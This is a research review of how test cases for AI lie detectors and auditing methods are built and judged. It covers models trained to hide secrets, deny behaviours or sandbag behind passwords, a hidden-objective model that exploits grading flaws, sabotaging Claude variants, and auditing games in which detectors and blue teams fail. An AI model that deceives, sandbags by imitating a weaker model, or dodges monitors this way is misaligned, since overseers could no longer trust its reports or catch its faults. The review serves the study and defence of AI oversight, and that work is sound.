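Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would help, since a red team could implant a belief and then assume the model held it. One way to implant a belief is to train the model on synthetic documents, as with some AuditBench models. But this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so testers have to check whether the model holds it, much as they would check any other model's beliefs. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check harder, because the model stops saying the things that would have confirmed it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

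The labels can be unreliable. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings and looked for answers under pressure that contradicted the model's neutral answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the ground truth, and about 25% of the labels changed.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to detect half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. The detectors may have learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general sign of lying. But the researchers also suggest that some of the labelled lies were reflexes or changed beliefs, in which case there was no common sign to learn. They add that a model may not know why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led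 models to choose it and then justify the choice without mentioning the star. The justification may have been an honest attempt to explain a choice whose cause the model couldn't access.

### Seven families of constructed models

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available constructed models and found that most came with little evidence of the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

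For the password-locked models, the AuditBench models and the models from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the creators had checked only the behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. A lie detector's low score on these models is therefore hard to interpret. The lack of a further check is not a flaw in the original experiments, though. The password-locked models, for example, clearly kept their abilities, since fine-tuning brought them back.

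In three other families, the model hid a word, followed an encoded instruction or underperformed when it saw certain phrases. Their creators kept the secret word, the decoded instructions or the test phrases out of the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. The models could still have learned a broader pattern of inputs and outputs without representing a secret. The best evidence that a model knew its secret came from the models that hide the user's gender, because their creators tested them on new questions where gender mattered but wasn't mentioned.

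Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary model, which has no planted secret, it falsely admitted to hidden goals and similar faults on 4 of 22 questions, and to deliberate underperformance on 3 of 11. It also confessed to four of the AuditBench behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from an AuditBench model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a denial may be a mistake rather than a lie.

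### Thirteen models that reason about what they hide

Cooney and colleagues then built models whose beliefs would be easier to check. They used two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before replying. They chose seven hidden behaviours. Four were adapted from AuditBench, including inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety. The other three were assuming the user is female, assuming the user is male, and underperforming on maths questions asked in English. Pairing each version of Qwen with each behaviour gave 14 models, but one didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13.

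To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and instructed Qwen to reason openly about what it was hiding but deny it in the reply. They collected Qwen's responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained Qwen on the results without the system prompt. In the tests, they kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief.

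Because the training data included the reasoning, the model might have just learned to recite it. So the researchers ran transfer tests, using new questions that made the belief relevant without asking about it. In one example, a user asks for a sentence about going to a bakery to be translated into French, which requires different endings on some words depending on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 assumed the gender they were trained to believe in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was female had assumed a male user 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles from a hedge fund.

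A score of 100% was unlikely, because many of these questions have acceptable answers that don't depend on the hidden belief. The bigger weakness is that only the gender and maths models, six of the 13, took the transfer tests, so the evidence for the other seven is their written reasoning. The 94% also counts what the models wrote in their reasoning, which is what training had shaped. A translation with feminine endings is better evidence, because it shows that the belief affects the model's work as well as its description of itself.

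### Detectors on prompted and trained lies

The study compared how well lie detectors worked on these models and on models that lied because of a prompt. For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying and one of 64 that encouraged honesty. For the trained lies, they asked each of the 13 models directly about its hidden behaviour and added control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knew the user's age.

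Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers. The Apollo probe learns from activations recorded under prompts that call for honesty or deception. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes/no answer. The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These are their median scores:

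| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paper's per-model results give somewhat different scores for the two original Qwen models on prompted lies, such as 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe, but the drop is large either way.

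The Apollo probe's low balanced accuracy of 0.52 is partly due to its cut-off. The researchers set each detector's cut-off so that it would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. At that setting, the Apollo probe flagged lies only about four percentage points more often than honest answers, which makes it almost useless for flagging lies. But its AUROC was 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's, so its scores still separated lies from honest answers to some extent.

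The subject of the lies also matters. Cooney and colleagues used the system prompts for the gender secret to make a Qwen model tell the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.51, so training doesn't explain their failure, at least for this secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably does explain its lower score on the trained models.

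Even that doesn't show that the trained models had become better liars. Training might have made lies harder for the probe to detect, or it might have made the denial a habit that the model no longer registers as false. The transfer tests show that the gender models often use the belief when it helps with a task, but they don't show that the belief is active when the models deny it.

### Why the judge's score is partly an artefact

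The fourth detector did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the reasoning but not the system prompt. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a verdict of lying.

This high score is partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the cases. They had trained the models to write down what they were hiding, and they removed responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show it. The test therefore excluded any model that lied without mentioning the lie in its reasoning, which is the kind the judge would be most likely to miss. The judge's scores on prompted lies show how much it depends on written reasoning. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two original Qwen models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, which don't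 write out their reasoning in the same way.

The judge's score therefore measures how well it can spot a lie that the model has described in writing. For that task, 0.82 is not especially high. The researchers point out that some of the labels may be wrong, so even a perfect detector might not reach 1. The models were also neither instructed nor trained to keep the lie out of their reasoning.

### Proving a belief is a form of lie detection

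The judge's advantage is one case of a more general circularity. To show that a constructed model is lying, the red team has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, and a procedure that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. The red team can therefore submit only models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. The test leaves out lies that no known procedure can expose, which may be the most important ones, and leaving them out will usually make detectors look better than they are.

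Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by verifying beliefs in the reasoning, which most of their detectors don't read, and keeping the evidence out of the reply. This helps, but a belief explicit enough to appear in the reasoning may also be easier to find in the activations. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much having one way to verify a belief makes it easier to detect by other means.

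Other kinds of evidence have similar weaknesses. A red team can undo the training that taught a model to conceal its secret and check whether the model then reveals it, but the data used for this must not teach the secret again. The team can write the start of the model's reply, but an opening that contains part of the answer may change what the model believes. It can read the belief from the activations, but it needs a reliable tool to do so. Or it can argue from how the model was trained, for instance by claiming that the model still knows widely known facts from its pretraining. This argument doesn't require detecting anything, but it assumes that later training left the knowledge intact.

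Whether the red team must show that the model still knows the truth depends on what the detector is for. A detector used as one of several auditing tools can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general, so the red team only has to show that the model misbehaves. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope. The strong hope is to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with a probability of at least 95%", which requires the red team to verify what the model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach of current methods.

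### Secrets planted by researchers

The three families of secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues show how testers can benefit from planting the secret themselves. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows instructions encoded in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal them. The third hides the user's gender.

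The researchers chose the secret, so they know what it is, and they checked that the models use it. For example, models in the first family should keep choosing the secret word when asked to give hints about any word. All three families did about as well on such checks as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt. The later transfer tests suggest that these results overstate how stable the belief about gender was.

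A smaller model, given the type of secret, then tried to guess each one. Its guesses were right more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender if the researchers wrote the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, or had that model continue the user's side of the conversation. Neither technique worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but asking for it in another language helped.

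Tools that read the activations were less successful when the model was asked directly for its secret. The researchers explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the activations may not contain it at that moment. A tool that finds nothing hasn't necessarily failed. The traces that narrow training leaves can also make a test too easy. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for two of the families contained no unrelated conversations, and the tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

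These models are also the least natural of the cases compared here. Each learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and the researchers warn that a secret learned gradually might spread more widely through the model and be harder to find.

### A suite of dishonest models

Anthropic's November 2025 suite of dishonest models has five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Asking a model to classify its own statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82–0.88. Even models trained to lie could recognise their lies when asked separately.

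The suite counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the model to know that a statement is false while making it. A model that recognises its lie in a separate conversation still has the knowledge that elicitation methods try to recover, but it may not have known that it was lying at the time.

The suite is somewhat more varied and natural than a set of planted secrets, because it also includes lies that arise from a model's ordinary training. In one setting, a model answers questions about dangerous science, and the user says that a correct answer will help cause harm. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly without that pressure. These labels depend on the answer key, and in another group's version of this dataset, an automated reviewer disagreed with the key in 34% of the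 cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. A similar check of Anthropic's version flagged only one label as wrong, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was right, though 15 questions may have had more than one correct answer.

### Censorship as a natural test

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political facts, which gives researchers models that conceal knowledge but weren't built for a test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) mainly studied two Qwen3 models. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, selected those that Qwen answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the test.

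To get the true answers, they sampled 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three responses and passed a check by another model. This establishes what is true, but not what Qwen knows. The evidence that Qwen knows these facts is that it sometimes gives the correct answer unprompted, and that elicitation methods with no information about the topics bring out many more of them.

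Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty. Showing the model 16 truthful answers to other questions also worked well, as did having it continue a plain text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both prompting techniques also made three much larger Chinese models more honest. No technique removed all the false answers.

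Some of the methods may have worked by weakening the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made the answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. The methods might work less well on a model with more robust training.

The best simple approach to lie detection was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini. Asking the smaller model directly whether its own last answer had been inaccurate produced more confessions after truthful answers than after false ones. The researchers left out answers whose accuracy was ambiguous, which made detection easier. They also labeled answers by factual accuracy, so some of the "lies" could be honest mistakes.

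Choosing methods by testing them only on constructed models can be misleading, because a method that works on planted secrets may not work on censored facts. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation was one of the best techniques for two of the planted secrets, but it made the censored models' answers less honest. A tool for finding interpretable features in the activations had also helped with planted secrets, but Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that it could bring out censored facts.

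Censorship is more natural than a planted secret, but it isn't necessarily strategic. Qwen may have learned to repeat official statements whenever a topic comes up, without trying to make anyone believe them. This matters less for elicitation, since the model clearly still knows many of the facts. Nobody can tell how many of the remaining 27% the smaller model knows, because a fact that no technique elicits looks the same as one the model never learned.

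## Separate teams and the access each is given

In most of the studies so far, the same researchers built the misleading cases and tested the methods on them. They knew what each model was hiding, so they could adjust a method until it found the secret. In an auditing game, separate teams do these jobs. The blue team knows nothing about how the red team trained the models and has to work out what is wrong with them, usually by a deadline.

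In the games below, the blue team mostly has to detect a fault, and only sometimes to recover what a model knows. So the games are better evidence about how to set up a test than about which elicitation method works best.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for these tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and that three of them identified it.

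All four teams examined a model that had something to hide. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, note that the game had no benign models, so it couldn't measure how often a team would raise a false alarm. An auditor of an ordinary model first has to decide whether it is hiding anything, but these teams only had to choose between explanations.

Four results are also too few to compare kinds of access, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the game with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed. Each agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into a readable form. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and agents tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents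 in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may be higher than the agents would achieve on a new model.

### Five models, three of them harmless

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI split into a red team and a blue team, with a referee. The red team submitted five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign controls. The blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give both sandbaggers at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, and present evidence that the referee found easy to follow.

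The restrictions on the blue team imitated a real evaluation. It couldn't see the red team's data or strategy, because an outside evaluator wouldn't know how a developer had trained a model. It couldn't try to identify the public model that each of the five test models was based on, because comparing a model with its original would reveal any loss of performance. It also couldn't compare the five models with one another, because a real evaluator may have only one model to test, and models from the same red team might share artificial similarities.

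The blue team had a trusted reference model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, the team wasn't allowed to train the models it was testing, because evaluators may not always have that option. In the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours, it could train them on up to sixteen correct demonstrations of a task. This limit simulated the position of an evaluator who has only a few answers written by people.

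The red team also had to prove that each sandbagger still had the ability it was hiding. When given the password, which couldn't contain any help, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task. A benign model could score at most 5 points below its original, because nobody can reliably distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that is hiding it. The red team could train its models to evade checks of their written answers, but couldn't train them to evade tools that read activations, because the researchers wanted to imitate a developer who keeps such tools out of training. The red team could still add harmless quirks to any model, and it chose some that it expected to set off the probes.

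### What the blue team concluded

These are the blue team's probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only, with quirks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
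| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the trusted reference | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling them all harmless. The team's probabilities are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because it could win only with values beyond the 90% and 50% marks.

Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. In the first phase, the team was most suspicious of Oak's answers on a reasoning benchmark (92%), where Oak wasn't sandbagging, and less suspicious of its answers to the hacking puzzles (75%), where it was.

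Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did badly. The blue team read transcripts, with help from AI agents, and looked for mistakes that seemed deliberate. But the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural, and the blue team reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Yew was the trusted reference with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team found it suspicious because it seemed too weak for its size. The ban on identifying the original models may have contributed to this false alarm, since a real evaluator would be free to check whether Yew was a copy.

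Most first-phase verdicts came from trying different prompts and looking for surprising improvements. The prompts included worked examples, Bible verses and instructions to underperform. Some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Because each model responded to different prompts, the trusted reference was a misleading guide to how much improvement was normal.

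Probes did better. The blue team trained them on true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks, and the researchers later found that the scores fell when the password was supplied. But the red team's quirks, double negatives and repeated answer options, also raised the probes' scores on Baobab and Oak, and the blue team couldn't subtract the effect. The blue team also tested each probe by telling the model to underperform and checking whether the score rose. Oak's probe failed this test, so the team rightly ignored it. The team didn't trust the other probes enough to rely on them, although doing so would have led to somewhat better verdicts.

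Training gave the clearest signal. After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, Cedar improved most on the tasks where it had been holding back most. But Baobab also improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference improved on some reasoning tasks. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the demonstrated moves.

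The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and lowered its probability to 49%. Access to training had corrected the team's verdict on Cedar, but it led the team to replace a correct verdict on Oak with a wrong one.

### What changes once the answers are known

After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration and its score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the blue team. They also found that Maple's high probe scores, one cause of the false alarm about it, disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations for comparison. Both fixes look more obvious to someone who knows the answers than to a blue team, which has to choose among many tasks and settings before it knows which ones matter. The researchers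 warn that a method's success after the game isn't strong evidence that it would have won.

Oak's 35-point improvement is also larger than the 13 points it gained with the password, so most of the improvement can't be hidden ability. An auditor who used it to measure sandbagging would have overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging.

The researchers concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on one demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and it does no harm if it also improves a benign model, whereas a detector has to distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones. This is encouraging for knowledge elicitation only where somebody can supply a correct demonstration of the same task, since training Oak on other tasks didn't unlock its performance.

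Taylor and Bloom, who helped run the game, think that part of the difficulty came from how they defined the models. A benign model may also do better with a different prompt because nobody has found the best one, which makes it structurally the same as a model with a password. They suggest training the benign models to full performance before the game, or requiring sandbaggers to represent their underperformance as deliberate, which these two sandbaggers probably didn't. Training the benign models fully would reduce false alarms in the game, but a real evaluator couldn't count on a benign model having been trained that way.

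To keep the teams apart, the researchers had to withhold information from their own colleagues and have every model and detection method ready on the same day, which left the blue team too little time to find out which methods it could trust. The red team was split between two organisations that didn't talk enough, and both sandbagging models ended up being versions of the same Llama model. Taylor and Bloom would now run such a game only if outsiders made up one of the teams.

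### Pairs of models and the value of a hint

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave their blue team two similar models, one clean and one altered, without saying which was which. The two performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks. The blue team had to pick the altered model and, if possible, work out what the alteration did. It could ask for hints. There were six rounds, the first two with image classifiers and the rest with language models:

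| Round | The altered model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels images with a small added mark as trucks | Best method picked the right model in 82% of pairs | 100% |
| 2 | Lacks its twin's protection against tampered images | Picked the right model | Not needed |
| 3 | Follows secret instructions about the user | Recovered the instructions | Not needed |
| 4 | Offers cures for incurable diseases | A difference in structure gave it away | Stories about cancer had happier endings |
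| 5 | Promotes a detergent brand | Weak signs only | Invented companies named after the brand |
| 6 | Has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Nothing useful | Book titles surprised it more than its twin |

The best method in the first round made tiny changes to images and measured how easily they pushed each model towards a wrong answer. The altered model was usually easier to push. One hint gave statistics about the colours in the training images and didn't help. Another was that 28% of the altered model's training images carried the label "truck", against 10% for its twin. When the team tested only pushes towards "truck", the method was right for all 50 pairs. A different method, which added random noise to the images, scored 58% without the same hint and 54% with it.

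Even when the team identified the altered model 100% of the time, it couldn't reconstruct the mark that triggered the fault. A test that only measures whether a team can identify the altered model can therefore make a method look more informative than it is. Some of the other results rest on very few pairs. One method was right for 11 of 15 pairs, but random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

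In the fourth round, the red team accidentally revealed which model it had altered. It had fine-tuned that model by adding small extra layers, which the unaltered model lacked. Anyone who listed the layers could identify the altered model without learning anything about its medical advice.

For the language models whose weights the blue team could inspect, hints helped more than tools did. Most attempts to compare activations or trace the causes of an answer gave noisy results, while ordinary questions about the topic named in the hint revealed the fault.

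In the tests of secret-keeping models by Cywiński and colleagues, the hint was the type of secret. It helped more with the user's gender than with the secret word, because the auditor had only one guess and a guess at gender would be right half the time by luck. Success rates from these tests don't measure how well an auditor would do without knowing that the secret was a gender or a word. For the models with instructions encoded in Base64, the researchers chose an auditor that couldn't decode them, since otherwise it could have read the secret in the prompt.

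### How closely a control should match

Benign control models can have too few oddities as well as too many. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it. One of the researchers, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability of being a saboteur at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

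The auditor identified only one saboteur from the agent's own summaries and average scores. Both benign models were generally erratic and misbehaved more than the released Claude, so the averages did not clearly distinguish them from the other two saboteurs. The auditor found those two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude. But both benign models also scored much worse than the released Claude, so using it as the reference would have made them look suspicious too. Controls with similar extra training, such as Baobab and Maple, are meant to avoid this problem.

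### Who gets access to what

The table compares the rules of the sandbagging game and the paired-model game, and gives a real situation similar to each kind of access or limit.

| Access or limit | Sandbagging game | Paired-model game | Real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue team: queries | Yes | Yes, and nothing else in round 3 | A customer or outside auditor sending prompts to a company's model |
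| Blue team: activations | Yes | Yes, except in round 3 | An auditor with deeper access from the developer |
| Blue team: weights | Yes, but no training in the first phase | Yes, except in round 3 | The developer's own staff, or anyone testing a downloadable model |
| Blue team: fine-tuning | Second phase only, with up to 16 demonstrations | Not among the methods tried | An evaluator who can write a few correct answers |
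| Blue team: training data | No | Only facts about it, as hints | Full access would resemble a developer's internal audit |
| Blue team: clean reference | A smaller model known to be safe | An unlabelled twin | An older trusted model, or a copy from before suspected tampering |
| Blue team: description of the fault | Underperformance, on a known list of tests | From nothing to strong hints | A specific worry, or a complaint from a user |
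| Red team: compute | Enough to retrain a model with 70 billion parameters | Enough for image classifiers and language models of 1–7 billion | A large developer, or a small group of attackers |
| Red team: knowledge of the method | Could train against checks of written answers, but not against probes | Some lessons from earlier rounds | A developer who keeps some detectors out of training, or an attacker who learns from past failures |
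| Red team: behaviour to retain | Full ability with the password | Near-equal performance on ordinary tasks | A model good enough to release |

Outside auditors of unreleased models generally have only the access in the first row, as Cywiński and colleagues note. The blue team in the sandbagging game therefore had more access than most real auditors and still lost. The agents that replayed the hidden-objective game had a tool for searching the training data, which neither of these blue teams had. That tool was one of the two that mattered most, so the agents' success is weak evidence of what an outside auditor could find.

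### Comparisons that mix several differences

Comparing results across these games is a poor way to rank kinds of access, because the games usually differ in several ways at once. Three of four teams succeeded in the hidden-objective game, while the only blue team in the sandbagging game failed. But the games had different faults and different models, and only the sandbagging game penalised false alarms, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one factor.

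The two phases of the sandbagging game come closer to a fair comparison because they used the same five models. However, they also used the same blue team, which began the second phase with its earlier suspicions and another 80 person-hours. Taylor and Bloom think the earlier methods may have misled the team. They would have preferred several blue teams, each with different access, over one team whose access grew during the game.

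An earlier trial game used simpler sandbaggers and three unmodified benign models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The researchers conclude that harmless quirks make false alarms much harder to avoid. That is plausible, but the trial also had different tasks, a 40-hour limit and a partly different blue team.

In the paired-model game, the blue team did better in round 3, when it had only queries, than in the later rounds, when it had full weights. Less access can't have helped, but the secret in round 3 was text in the prompt, which a model can repeat, while in the later rounds the red team had changed the model's weights. One of ten attempts with the same trick in round 3 revealed the whole secret. The researchers saved only the conversations with the altered model in that round, so there is no record of what the clean twin would have said.

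Sheshadri and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing one thing at a time. The same AI agent investigated the same 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. With chat alone, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts helped most, and the best of these raised the figure to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession.

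These figures measure what one agent did with each tool, which may be less than the tool allows. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never tried. When a second model used this technique for the agent, it became the most successful of all. A blue team may likewise fail with a given kind of access because it lacks time or skill, and with only one team there is no way to tell whether that was the reason.

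## Hidden test cases and red teams that adapt

Giving the same cases to many blue teams makes it easier to tell a weak method from a weak team. But the more detectors people try on the same cases, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance, even if none of the detectors works.

### How designers fit the cases they can see

Suppose a designer tries 100 useless detectors on the same 400 statements, half of them true and half false. Each detector has an expected accuracy of 50%, but its measured accuracy varies with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025. The highest of 100 independent scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best detector will seem to be about 56% accurate, though it should still get about 50% on new statements.

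The problem gets worse when designers use earlier scores to decide what to do next. Suppose the designer reverses the verdicts of every detector that scored below 50% and then lets all 100 vote on each statement. After the reversals, each detector is right about 52% of the time on those 400 statements, and the majority vote is right about 65% of the time. On new statements, the vote is still no better than guessing. The designer can do this using only the scores, without seeing the statements or the answers.

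*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about machine-learning contests, describes an attack of this kind. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the attack's false gain grows like √(*k*/*n*), whereas picking the best of *k* unrelated detectors gains only about √(log *k* / *n*). Few designers would carry out the attack on purpose, but many do a milder version of it when they keep the components that raised the score and drop the rest.

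Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, this limits the error in the best score to the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 100 submissions and 400 items, that expression is about 0.3, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger test sets.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the procedure reports the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. In a simulation where the labels were random, ordinary reuse of the held-out set produced a classifier that seemed more than 60% accurate. The new procedure correctly showed that the classifier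 did no better than chance.

Both remedies deal with luck in the choice of items, but they don't help when all the items share a misleading feature. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, show how much such a feature can matter. They used a dataset from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest statements by four open models. In this dataset, a model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question. They scored the statements along 1,000 random directions in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and about one direction in forty separated lies from honest statements with an AUROC above 0.926.

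A random direction can do this well because nearly all the lies in the dataset are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Any direction that responds to the wording of a denial will rank most lies above most honest answers. A designer who tried 100 random directions would probably find two or three like this. Exposing them takes a different kind of case, preferably one the designer has never seen, because a larger sample of the same kind of lie wouldn't do it.

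### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, applied this idea on a larger scale than earlier tests. The research group Cadenza Labs ran it with the funder Schmidt Sciences and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. The organisers wanted to know which methods detect lies best and how much access to a model's internals helps.

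Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for dataset builders for a lie-detection contest, asked red teams to build fixed datasets of lies that models had produced themselves, and to keep them private until the contest was over. The datasets had to go beyond the kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, and the blue teams had to build general detectors instead of one for each dataset. A red team could earn $25,000 plus up to $2,000 for computing. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the contest's public page, nine independent teams built the datasets, and detectors would be ranked by their average AUROC across the hidden datasets.

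EleutherAI, which competed, reports that 30 blue teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation and query both the suspect model and a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models came from three families, had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in various styles. Detectors ran without internet access and had 30 minutes for each dataset of 400 conversations.

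The organisers supplied some development data and scored submissions on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. Teams didn't see the conversations in these sets, but for most of the contest they could submit every half hour and get a new score. A designer needs only these repeated scores to use the voting trick, so the validation sets were only partly hidden.

In the first week of the contest, a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track, above every white-box entry and far above EleutherAI's 0.71. The organisers disqualified the entry because it used a stronger judge model than the rules allowed, but the score had already led EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods.

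The two validation sets also differed greatly in difficulty. The organisers' baseline, in which the trusted model judged each conversation, had an average AUROC of 0.961 on Iris but only 0.53 to 0.61 on Notus, so half of the validation score was near its maximum from the start. EleutherAI reached 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus in the second week. It later found that two submissions could differ by a few thousandths on the leaderboard and behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Differences that small mean little anyway, because if each of the six combinations of model and validation set had 400 balanced conversations, chance alone would shift the average AUROC by about 0.005.

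EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month and finished at 0.945 in the white-box track and 0.926 in the black-box track. On the last day, after a burst of small improvements, SAIN, a team from Groningen, passed it with about 0.97 and 0.95. Last-minute tuning can cause overfitting, but SAIN's lead was several times larger than the likely sampling error. SAIN's detector was probably better on Iris and Notus, though this doesn't show that it was better on other lies.

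### The private test

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the averages of the 30 published entries over eight of them, and the top entry scored 0.868. They don't name the teams behind the entries, so we can't tell from their figures whether SAIN stayed ahead of EleutherAI. The best score was about 0.10 lower than on the validation sets. This may be due to overfitting, or to new kinds of lie in the hidden datasets that were harder to detect. To measure overfitting separately, the organisers would also have to score the final detectors on new conversations made in the same way as Iris and Notus.

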